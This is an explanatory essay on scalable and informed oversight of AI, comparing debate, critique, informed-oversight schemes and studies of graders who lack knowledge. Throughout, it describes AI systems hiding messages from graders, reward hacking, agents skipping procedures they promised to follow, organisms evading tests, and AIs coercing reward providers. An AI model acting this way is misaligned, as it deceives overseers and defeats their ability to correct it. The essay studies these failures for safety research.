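In one example, the AI fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and the work is good if the rest can be completed. Unlike a newspaper Sudoku, the grid must be very large and have many solutions. The AI finds a full solution but hands over only part of it. The grader can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the AI's partial grid can be completed.

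Another example uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. One such function, SHA-256, turns any input into 256 binary digits. Suppose an output is good if it comes from applying SHA-256 to an input made of 111 followed by exactly 100 more binary digits. The AI can produce a good output instantly by choosing such an input and doing the calculation. No shortcut is publicly known, so a grader who sees only the output might have to try about 10³⁰ inputs to check it, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion inputs per second.

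The goal can also be reversed, so that an output is good if no such input produces it. The AI should then pick 256 digits at random, since almost no random string comes from such an input. But the strings that these inputs do produce look just as random, so the grader cannot tell whether the AI followed the instructions.

Arbital's last example is an AI that should draw pictures of cats without hiding messages in them, for instance by slightly changing the colors of certain pixels. A grader who cannot detect the messages must give the same score to a picture with a hidden message and one without. As with acknowledged ignorance in the hundred questions, training then does not favor the better output.

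### Proving that work is good and proving that it is bad

According to a comment beneath the Arbital article, these examples differ in whether the AI can prove that its work is good. In the Sudoku example and the first one-way function example, it can do so by revealing the full grid or the input it used. The grader can check either one quickly and refuse to reward work that comes without a proof, so the grader's ignorance does little harm.

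For the cat picture and the reversed one-way function, a short proof can show only that the work is bad. An AI that hid a message could explain how to read it, and an AI that used a forbidden input could reveal it, but both would lose their reward. An honest AI has no comparable proof to offer. According to the comment, realistic work usually has many arguments on both sides, so the difficulty is getting the AI to provide the negative ones. This difficulty is severe in safety assessments, where one recorded example can prove that a system is willing to deceive people but no short demonstration can prove that it never would.

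One idea is to reward the AI for informing the grader as well as for good work. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, explains that the simple version fails because, when an explanation would lower the grader's verdict, the AI gets more reward by withholding it or by choosing work that is easy to explain but not especially good. Saunders proposes that the grader judge each output before reading its explanation, but with all earlier explanations in mind, and reward only explanations that contain something new.

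Suppose the AI finds a new way to hide messages in pictures. The first time, it gets the most reward by submitting the picture and explaining the trick, because both are rewarded. After that, the grader knows how to check for the trick, so neither the picture nor the explanation gets much reward. The AI has no reason to keep the trick secret for later, because training treats each picture as a separate episode.

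The proposal depends on explanations that help with future cases. A grader who learns how one hiding method works can catch every picture that uses it, but knowing one forbidden input to SHA-256 doesn't help with the next string. Saunders also acknowledges that explaining is hard to learn, because each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once, and that an AI may be able to use a trick for some time before it can explain it well.

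In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders considers how to discourage concealment that the grader would rarely detect. The scheme requires that the developer can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment, and that the AI correctly understands how the rewards work. If a random hint exposes the AI one time in 1,000, and concealment otherwise gains it one point, a penalty of more than 999 points makes concealment lose points on average. For the reversed one-way function, though, a hint would be a guess at the forbidden input. The chance of a correct guess is about one in 10³⁰, so the AI would never experience the penalty in training.

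The grader could also read the AI's thoughts. Arbital notes that this would give the grader everything the AI used to choose its output, but only if the grader understood how the AI's mind works. The article expresses hope for a solution that would assume much less about the AI.

### Everything the AI knew

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines a more demanding standard, informed oversight, in which the grader must know everything the AI knew and always endorse outputs correctly. The AI's knowledge here includes things it couldn't put into words, such as rules of thumb built in by training, much as a person might have biases that affect their decisions without their noticing.

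A grader who meets this standard also meets Arbital's condition. Suppose the grader knows K, everything the AI knows, and some further facts, M, and scores each output at its expected quality given both. The AI's best prediction of the score is

E[E[Q(y) | K, M] | K] = E[Q(y) | K].

If a grader knows everything the AI knows, averaging the grader's score over the facts the AI lacks gives the AI's own estimate, so the AI cannot predict any error in the score. A grader can also be efficient in this sense without knowing everything the AI knows, because some facts have no bearing on the output's quality. For example, a grader of well sites needs the survey but not the AI's knowledge of French poetry.

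Neither standard protects people from dangers that the AI doesn't know about. The report's example is an AI that designs a new compound without realizing how destructive it is. The report classifies these cases as mistakes, which call for other precautions, such as testing.

Both parts of the definition are necessary. A grader who knows everything the AI knows may still prefer longer answers or answers that match the grader's opinions. The report suggests that developers could model such biases and correct for them, much as Lang and Forré propose for mistaken beliefs.

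Because full informed oversight is ambitious, the report also describes amplified oversight, which aims for equally good feedback on one output at a time. If an AI writes a contract several thousand pages long, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check whether it does what the client wants. But if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

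Some reasons may be harder to pass on. An AI might learn from a huge dataset that thousands of faint features of a scan together suggest a disease, but have no short explanation that a doctor could check. The report says that amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but most of its methods rely on explanations or arguments.

### Letting the better-informed party decide

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies when it would be right to let an AI decide because it knows more than the person. In the game, a person and an AI want exactly the same outcome, but each may have information the other lacks. The AI can act, shut itself off, or wait for the person to approve the action or stop it.

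They prove that the person and the AI can do as well as possible with the AI always waiting if its information adds nothing to the person's, and with the AI never waiting if the person's information adds nothing to its own. The better-informed party doesn't need to know the full truth. It is also enough if one party can tell the other everything it knows, since the other can then decide alone.

When each knows something different, it can be best to divide the decision. In one example, an AI writes code to delete some files. The AI knows which version of the operating system the code suits, and the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

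| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the person should approve only when the computer runs version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code for version 1.0 immediately and asks only about code for version 2.0, partly because the person can then infer from being asked which code the AI has written. If the AI could tell the person which code it had written, they would avoid both bad combinations and average 2.

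Giving the person more information can mean the AI does best by asking less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 when the person learns the full version number instead of just the first digit. To get the higher payoff, the AI has to run one kind of code without asking, whereas it should always ask when the person learns only the first digit. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can lower the payoff if the person ignores what the AI's decision to ask reveals.

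These results do not justify leaving decisions to an AI trained on approval, because the AI and the person in the game have the same goal. In the well example, the AI has good reason to share the survey because it also aims to get water. If it aimed to get approval instead, it might get more by withholding the survey.

### Critique and debate

The simplest form of AI assistance is critique, in which one model points out problems in another's work and the grader decides whether they are real. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews two experiments. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model consistently helped people identify problems in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to catch bugs, and people who used it caught more than people working alone.

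A critique can also be wrong or misleading, so a grader may need help judging it. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI argue before a human judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's arguments. The possible arguments form an enormous tree, with every claim branching into reasons and objections, but the judge has to follow only one path. If the debaters play perfectly, the honest one steers toward a branch where the judge can see that the other is wrong.

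Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives an idea of how much debate could achieve. A judge with limited time who reads a single proof can settle problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time. PSPACE also includes problems for which only a "no" answer has a short proof.

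Real debaters are imperfect, so debate works only if it is harder to lie without being caught than to refute a lie. In an obfuscated argument, a debater divides a false claim into many steps, one of which is wrong, but neither debater knows which. If there are 1,000 steps and the honest debater must pick one to challenge, the chance of finding the error is one in 1,000. Researchers, including Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, have designed versions of debate to reduce this problem, but the Google DeepMind report still describes it as open.

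A copy of the AI may also lack the fact the judge needs. If the first debater produced a string from a forbidden input, the second cannot find that input any more easily than the judge can, because the copies share what they learned in training but not the choices one made while working. A critic that could read the first debater's reasoning might find the input there. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues describe, even honest assistants might fail to discover everything the AI has learned.

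### Missing facts and missing ability

Many early debate experiments hid information from the judge. Often, the debaters could read a story but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Two studies with human debaters found no significant benefit. Michael and colleagues (2023) later found that debate helped with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains with language model debaters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the story, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding the right passage.

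Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak language models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate had no statistically significant advantage over asking the judge to answer the question directly. In an experiment by Rein (2024), people with no coding experience judged debates about code, and the results were also mostly negative.

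These experiments test different kinds of help. A judge who lacks a passage can often use it as soon as someone quotes it, but a judge who cannot program may see all the code and arguments and still not know which argument is right. The Google DeepMind report points out that neither hiding a passage nor using a weak model as the judge closely matches people supervising a superhuman AI. Hiding a passage doesn't affect the judge's ability to reason, whereas future AI systems may also reason better than their judges and be more persuasive. Using a weak model captures more of that difference, but the model may be too weak to follow the debate at all.

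*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested the harder case again with newer models. A proposer solved a problem, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer with no critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one colored grid into another.

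They scored the judge's verdicts using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most answers are correct.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
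| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |

The small changes in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the AI to produce more like it.

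Debate helped when the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than a judge who saw only the problem and the answer. The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairs, judges who reached correct verdicts had usually worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. In the other two pairs, they did this much less often when there was a critic. With gpt-oss, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, as the judge began summarizing what the debaters said instead of checking it.

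After reading only the opening statements, the judge reached the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. One independent criticism was therefore nearly as useful as a full debate and used fewer resources.

The study shows that a critic can help a less able judge who has all the information, even on puzzles where the judge alone solves only one in eight. But the researchers tested only five pairs of critic and judge, and did not train a model on the improved verdicts. In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, so the quality of the feedback depended on the critic. The researchers recommend checking whether the critic beats the judge before using debate. That check requires correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks where people most need help.

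The same paper summarizes work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in four games: debate, Mafia, a war game and a game about finding backdoors in code. At a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

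Developers might keep each gap small by using a chain of overseers, in which people check a slightly stronger AI, which then helps check the next AI in the chain. But failures can accumulate. If each step succeeded 90% of the time and failures were independent, a chain of five steps would succeed only 59% of the time.

### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

Another problem is that human judges usually know something about how reliable the AI is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four difficult questions each, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model before giving a final answer. They knew it was usually right, and its initial answer was correct for three of each person's four questions.

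Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 56% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all its initial answers. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, so they showed some discernment but still moved toward its wrong answers.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but they also trusted the model less when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

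In a second study, people went online to research the claims in a model's long answers, some with the model's guidance on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage.

Always deferring to the model makes a grader's approval useless for training. If the model is right 75% of the time, the grader also approves the 25% of answers that are wrong, so the approval contains no information about which answers to change. Deferring to such a model is still sensible for someone who just wants an answer.

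Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more optimistic experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy adds less as models learn more of what people know, and it does not require anyone to detect a mistake in an argument.

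Careful questioning sometimes worked. The researchers examined 72 conversations after which people gave the right answer although the model's initial answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or both. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer this time.

### Arguments that people cannot evaluate

Bowkis and colleagues argue that these difficulties will be especially serious when AI agents research whether the next AI is safe. The agents' solutions may depend on arguments that no person can follow, for example because they use concepts that people don't have or rules of thumb that an AI learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers may also miss simple mistakes because no human researcher would make them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the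 AI being tested that it is in a test.

Debate and similar methods divide a hard judgment into easier ones, but some of the parts would still be hard, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different, more capable system. Experts might disagree about this even after hearing every argument. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research.

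Putting the parts back together is also difficult. Debate typically treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so if every step is right, the conclusion is too. A safety assessment has to combine uncertain results that may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. If all ten would be wrong if a shared assumption were false, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

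Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read closely. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these studies, and the first would get a higher score for better predictions. Reviewers would then have fewer results to combine. But the score measures how well the new studies match the original research, so if the original research all relied on the same false assumption, the new studies could get a perfect score for repeating its conclusions.

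One possible reply to the argument is that people do not always need to follow a piece of reasoning to know that it is right. If a computer had checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, they could accept the proof without understanding it. Computer checking could help with the mathematical parts of safety research, but it would not settle the main question of whether an AI is scheming, because nobody has a formal statement of what it means for an AI not to be scheming that a computer could check against a real system.

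Developers might also avoid incomprehensible arguments by increasing AI capabilities in small steps. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each AI helps assess a successor that is only somewhat more capable. The Google DeepMind report likewise assumes that capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps, so researchers could test their methods as they go. Small steps would make each new argument easier to follow, but a mistake in one assessment could lead developers to use an untrustworthy AI in the next.

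A third possibility is to rely on AI systems without evaluating all their arguments. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which appeared before the paper, describes a range of options. At one end, developers take precautions that would work even if the AI were a saboteur. At the other, they trust it with everything and would be in trouble if it were seriously misaligned. In between, they could rely on the AI for some work while keeping weaker precautions.

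If people deferred to the AI, they would not need to understand every argument, but they would still need good reason to trust it. In the game that Garber and colleagues study, a better-informed AI can safely decide alone because it has the same goals as the person. A safety assessment is supposed to establish whether an AI's goals match in this way, so the developer cannot assume they do when deciding whether to accept the AI's own assessment.

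## One problem or two: the arguments compared

Some failures fit both explanations. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies AI agents that promise to follow a procedure but don't. For example, an agent might write that it will read each file individually, but then process them all with a single command. Its text is the same whether or not it keeps the promise, and nine people who saw only the text could not reliably tell which had happened. One theorem in the paper treats this gap as reward hacking, because a reward based only on the text gives the agent no incentive to follow the procedure. Another treats it as a limit on oversight, because the text contains limited information about the behavior.

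Both analyses are correct, but they suggest different fixes. A more accurate model of the nine raters would have reproduced their confusion. The gap became measurable when auditors could see a record of the agent's commands, information they had previously lacked.

### The case for one problem

The argument that proxy gaming covers everything has three premises:

1. Training selects for approval.
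2. Approval and correctness diverge where graders lack knowledge.
3. Optimizing a measure that diverges from its target is what Goodhart's law describes.

If all three are true, an AI that benefits from its graders' ignorance is gaming a proxy, and nobody needs a second explanation.

Premise 1 is roughly true of outputs that training scores, although *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that RLHF maximizes a model of human judgment rather than the judgment itself. A bigger exception is questions that training leaves out. If developers train only on questions that graders can judge, training never rewards or penalizes the AI's answers to hard questions. The AI may still tell people what they want to hear about hard questions, but not because it was rewarded for doing so on those questions.

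Premise 2 is true of some kinds of ignorance, but neither random mistakes nor admitted ignorance favors wrong answers. Approval and correctness can also diverge when the grader doesn't lack knowledge. The forum post *Deceptive failures short of full catastrophe* describes how a researcher named Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying themselves. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones, but organisms that used their speed-boosting tricks only some of the time still passed by chance. The organisms had no knowledge that Ofria lacked, and he could see the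 true copying rates in the main environment, but his test was a bad measure under strong selection.

Premise 3 depends on how broadly people read Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) counts any exploitation of gaps in an evaluation system as reward hacking. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the law to objectives that omit something relevant to the goal, and argues that optimizing such an objective will sacrifice any amount of what it omits for a tiny gain in what it includes. A fact that graders don't know is easy to describe as such an omission.

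Narrower readings exclude some of these cases. Under Laidlaw's definition, approval counts as a proxy only if it correlates with correctness in ordinary cases, and for the honest AI in the hundred-question example the correlation is negative. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists Goodhart's law and "partially observed goals" as separate causes of reward hacking, among several others. Its example of Goodhart's law is a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach. Bleach use normally correlates with clean offices, but not once the robot starts pouring bleach down the drain. Its example of a partially observed goal is a robot rewarded for seeing few messes, which can earn the reward by closing its eyes. The bleach measure worked until the robot optimized it, whereas the other reward relied on an incomplete view of the office from the start.

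So the argument works if "Goodhart's law" has its broad meaning, but the broad meaning no longer indicates what would fix the failure. Suppose reviewers approve three bad programs written by an AI. The first got a high reward because the reward model overrates long comments, and the second because its reviewer had only two minutes. The third relies on a hardware quirk that the AI inferred from test data and that no reviewer knows about. In all three cases, training optimized a measure that had diverged from quality. Training the reward model on more verdicts would address the first failure, and giving the reviewer an extra hour would address the second, but neither would reveal the hardware quirk.

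People who favor the broad reading can answer that it makes a useful prediction. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, developers tend to patch one kind of gaming and then find another in something they weren't monitoring. Someone who treats each case as a separate engineering fault will keep being surprised. The broad reading also comes with a general remedy, which is to optimize less. *Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends a limit on optimization because nobody can work out in advance where the damage will start.

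*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this with two theoretical results. Unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will cause a catastrophe. But even a reward with little information can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

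Limiting optimization helps less when graders lack knowledge. In the example of the hundred questions, suppose the AI starts by guessing, and training teaches it the 70 answers that the grader judges correctly before it teaches the grader's 30 mistakes. The number of right answers rises from 50 to 85 and then falls to 70. A developer who stopped at the right moment would get 85, but the AI knows 95 answers. Stopping early keeps the AI from learning the grader's mistakes but doesn't teach it to report what it knows, so it would still be guessing on the 30 hard questions. If the AI is honest to begin with, each step toward the grader's beliefs reduces the number of right answers, so the developer would do best not to train it at all.

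### The case for two problems

The opposing argument begins by giving developers a perfect measure of their graders' judgment:

1. Suppose the reward reproduces the graders' verdicts exactly.
2. Some facts are latent to every grader.
3. The reward cannot depend on facts that are latent to every grader.
4. So on questions about those facts, an AI that imitates the graders earns at least as much as an honest one.

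The failure would then survive every improvement in how developers measure human judgment, which makes it look like a different problem.

Premise 2 needs care because a fact is latent only to particular people at a particular time. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers worked out its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it by sight. Johann Galle did so with a telescope in September 1846, and found it within one degree of the calculated position. A grader without a telescope could therefore have judged many claims about Neptune quite well.

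Their drone example fits the argument less well. The drone streams its camera images and laser measurements to a person, who sees everything the AI sees but cannot interpret the laser data, so the AI can make much better guesses about the size and shape of nearby objects. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to be about facts that no grader can observe or infer well in time for training. Sometimes developers can wait until graders learn the facts, as when shoppers rated a chatbot's advice after learning how their purchases had turned out.

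Premise 3 is too strong as stated. Amodei and colleagues mention a mathematical result that seems to contradict it. When an agent sees only part of the world, there is always a reward that depends only on its actions and observations but is equivalent to the true objective. Roughly, this reward is the expected value of what the agent has achieved, given what it has seen. Calculating it requires all of the agent's observations and an accurate model of the world, and they note that such rewards are often too complicated to use. The person watching the drone has the observations but not the model, and the grader who judged the well sites lacked the AI's survey. So a reward can depend on a latent fact only as far as the grader can infer it.

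With those corrections, the conclusion follows for graders who score each answer by how likely they think it is to be right. The imitator scores higher than the honest AI on questions where the graders are confidently wrong, and the two tie on questions where the graders admit ignorance or that training leaves out. An ideal Bayesian grader who already knew how reliable this particular AI was would be an exception.

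One correct reply is that even perfect human judgment is only a proxy for truth. The argument therefore doesn't show that the failure lies outside Goodhart's law, only that copying the graders more exactly won't fix it. But the gap between the graders and the truth is harder to detect than the other gaps. Developers can discover a reward model's mistakes by asking the graders, and a hasty grader's mistakes by asking a careful one. If no grader knows the fact, developers have no better measure of truth to compare the graders' approval with.

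A second reply is that fully informed judgment would not fail. If a perfect proxy means fully informed judgment, premises 1 and 2 conflict, because a fully informed grader knows everything relevant that the AI knows. The reply succeeds by including the missing knowledge in the definition of a perfect proxy.

People who accept this reply and people who see two problems would therefore fund much of the same research, because both groups want graders to learn what the AI knows.

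Copying human judgment perfectly also leaves a failure that has little to do with latent facts. *The Veto Variable* suggests, as an inference rather than an experimental finding, that the easiest way for a capable optimizer to raise a proxy may be to influence the people who define and enforce it. A reward that follows the graders' judgment exactly also follows any change the AI makes to that judgment. Amodei and colleagues similarly worried that an AI could earn reward by coercing the people who provide it. Such coercion could work even on a grader who knew every relevant fact.

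### A failure of generalization

On a third reading, the problem that remains after developers fix the reward is a failure of generalization. An AI that learned only from correct verdicts can still repeat its graders' mistakes on harder questions.

Friedl and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization and derive their impossibility theorem from a more general lemma about any two goals that training does not distinguish. The lemma does not involve human ignorance, so it applies equally to a robot that learns to go to the green door because the exit was always green in training.

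*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, the reward or training data favor something the designers don't want. In goal misgeneralization, they are compatible with several goals, and the AI learns the wrong one. A grader who is confidently wrong during training causes specification gaming. A grader who admits ignorance, or whom the developers never ask, leaves more than one goal compatible with the training, which can lead to goal misgeneralization. The same gap in a grader's knowledge can therefore lead to either failure, depending on whether the grader gives a wrong judgment or none.

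The grader's ignorance still matters under the generalization reading. Take the engineer who can judge simple code but misses subtle bugs in harder code. If she learned to spot those bugs, the developers could add the harder code to training, and an AI that imitated her old mistakes would lose reward. Even if she didn't, the AI would be honest about the harder code if the training method happened to favor AIs that report their beliefs. Either change would prevent the failure, so the failure requires both her ignorance and a training method that favors imitating her mistakes over reporting beliefs.

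Goodhart's law fits this case poorly. In the law's extremal form, selection pushes the AI into a region where the measure stops working. Here, the change comes from people asking the AI harder questions after training ends, not from selection.

Taylor and co-authors (2016) listed the two needs as separate topics among eight for research. One was informed oversight, and another was training systems to detect and report cases that their training data don't settle. A system with that ability might flag the harder code instead of labeling it, but it would first have to recognize that "correct" and "what the engineer thinks is correct" both fit its training.

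### What each remedy would remove

The table compares five changes a developer might make. A fully informed grader knows everything relevant that the AI knows and judges it correctly. A learning bias toward honesty means training favors an honest AI over an imitator when both earn the same reward.

| Change | Fixes a reward model that mispredicts graders? | Fixes confident errors in training? | Fixes ties where graders admit ignorance? | Fixes imitation on questions left out of training? |
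|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reward model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weaker optimization | Partly | Partly, if the AI has not yet learned the errors | No | No |
| Grader who admits ignorance | No | Turns them into ties | No | No |
| Fully informed grader | No | Yes | Yes | Only if developers add the questions |
| Learning bias toward honesty | No | Only if it outweighs the reward | Yes | Yes |

A perfect reward model would still be worth having, since Yang and colleagues report that language models acting as judges favor longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own work. But they also describe how an AI trained against a judge with no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing. A judge that faithfully copies a person who finds those answers convincing would not prevent this.

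Yang and colleagues are also cautious about weaker optimization. They write that changing the training settings can delay a failure but does not "supply the missing external anchor." The Google DeepMind report notes that an AI that explores less is less likely to discover reward hacks but also less likely to find creative solutions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines MONA, a method that limits optimization more selectively. To target reward hacks that take several steps, MONA restricts how far ahead the agent plans and relies on an overseer to judge the long-term consequences. The paper acknowledges that the agent then depends on the quality of the oversight, which developers have to secure separately.

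Admitted ignorance and a weak bias toward honesty (the last row) are more useful together than apart. In the hundred-question example, a grader who admits ignorance leaves the 30 hard answers unsettled, and a weak bias toward honesty is outweighed when the grader is confidently wrong. Together they yield 95 right answers, although nobody has learned anything new about the questions. That sounds much easier than telling the grader everything the AI knows. But graders would have to recognize their ignorance almost perfectly, because one confident error on a question the AI can answer is enough to put the imitator ahead. Developers would also need evidence that the bias exists on questions they cannot check. Experiments with probes on quirky models are encouraging on this point, but experiments in which something more prominent than truth misled the probes are not.

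Honesty is also of limited use if training has corrupted the AI's beliefs. The Google DeepMind report gives the example of a hypothetical AI that trades stocks, earns reward for profits and loses reward only when someone catches it trading on inside information. Training might select for an AI that sincerely believes its trades are legitimate, and so would honestly deny doing anything wrong if asked.

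### Where researchers put the problem

Amodei and colleagues classed reward hacking as a problem of wrong objectives, and scalable oversight as a problem of objectives that are impractical to evaluate often. In their example, a cleaning robot's real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every attempt, so training uses signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. They expected these signals to make reward hacking worse, so they saw the two problems as linked.

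This classification favors research on getting more out of a few time-consuming evaluations. One proposal is an agent that sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and learns which easy-to-measure signals predict it. The proposal assumes that careful inspection gives the right answer, so it helps little when a user could inspect the work for a week and still judge it wrongly.

Paul Christiano's division comes closer to the case of missing knowledge. He separates informed oversight, capability amplification and reward hacking. Informed oversight is needed when a decision's quality depends on how the AI reached it. For example, a grader may not be able to tell whether a painting is original without knowing which other works the AI drew on. Capability amplification addresses the grader's reasoning, since an AI trained on a person's predictions of long-term consequences is in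 some sense limited by how well that person predicts them. Reward hacking covers actions that exploit a flaw in the reward.

Christiano expects that an overseer who could properly evaluate an AI's actions could probably also detect attacks on the reward, though the evaluation process itself would still need protection. The argument for treating the two as one problem then runs in the opposite direction, because much of the gaming results from the grader's limits. This suggests improving graders' knowledge and reasoning before building defenses against particular hacks.

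Google DeepMind's report lists amplified oversight, the remedy for missing knowledge, under specification gaming. For goal misgeneralization, it relies mainly on robust training, which widens the range of situations an AI trains on. A developer who followed this plan would improve the graders first and then decide where to use them. The plan suits confident errors well but unsettled goals less well. The report acknowledges that better oversight may not be enough to elicit what a model knows, and that training may therefore also need a regularizer. Bowkis and colleagues similarly divide the open problems into scalable oversight and generalization.

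Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, gives the most weight to the lack of ground truth. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. If people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether something is wrong, they can fix it and check again, but they cannot do this when the problems are too subtle for them to notice. Hubinger considers reward hacking that people can easily detect a much easier problem and expects developers to cope with it. Hubinger describes inner alignment as getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

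Hubinger therefore wants interpretability that can reveal misalignment when behavior no longer does, and oversight methods that can improve without access to correct answers. Another priority is to build models with known flaws, so that researchers can study how misalignment generalizes where they can measure it.

Hubinger also wrote that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. In the 2026 Transformer news article *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike agreed that researchers were still working "on easy mode."

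The article also quotes more optimistic researchers. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but much would break down once models were far beyond human ability. Their disagreement depends partly on whether people will notice the failures. Developers can learn from a reward hack that somebody catches, but they have no reason to change anything if every grader approves a wrong answer.

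The name of the problem is also in dispute. *Deceptive failures short of full catastrophe* uses "camouflage" for specification gaming that leaves people with false beliefs about a model's behavior. In the comments, a reader asked how this differed from a failure of scalable oversight. The author replied that most important cases were both, but that the robotic hand was only camouflage, because the graders were hindered by a bad view, not by a superhuman AI. But a developer who checked only a system's immediate effects and missed terrible long-term ones would have an oversight failure without camouflage.

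The reader came to prefer "camouflage" for cases like the robotic hand, but noted that Anthropic used "scalable oversight" to include graders who lack the information to give good feedback. The choice of term affects what people work on. Research on supervising superhuman systems would be an expensive way to solve the robotic hand problem, where graders needed a better view of depth. But calling every such case camouflage could draw attention to how the AI hides things and away from facts that nobody has hidden and graders still cannot understand.

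### Whether a list of proxy problems needs another entry

Suppose someone lists the main difficulties of alignment, and the only entry relevant to work humans cannot judge is that every measurable objective is a proxy and optimization breaks proxies. One way to check that the list is complete is to ask whether a developer who had dealt with everything on it would still have trouble with such work.

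If "proxy" means the reward model or hasty verdicts, missing knowledge needs its own entry on the list, because a developer could fix both and still train an AI that knows 95 answers to give only the ones its grader believes. If "proxy" means any gap between the reward and the truth, the proxy gaming entry already covers missing knowledge. But that entry then combines faults that developers can find by checking with faults that no available check would reveal, and people using the list would have to separate the two before they could start work.

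The list should therefore have a separate entry for graders who lack knowledge that the AI uses and who cannot tell what they are missing. By the same criterion, it also needs an entry for generalization, because even a fully informed grader can only judge the questions that developers include. The original entry should stay, since Ofria's organisms beat his test without using any knowledge he lacked.

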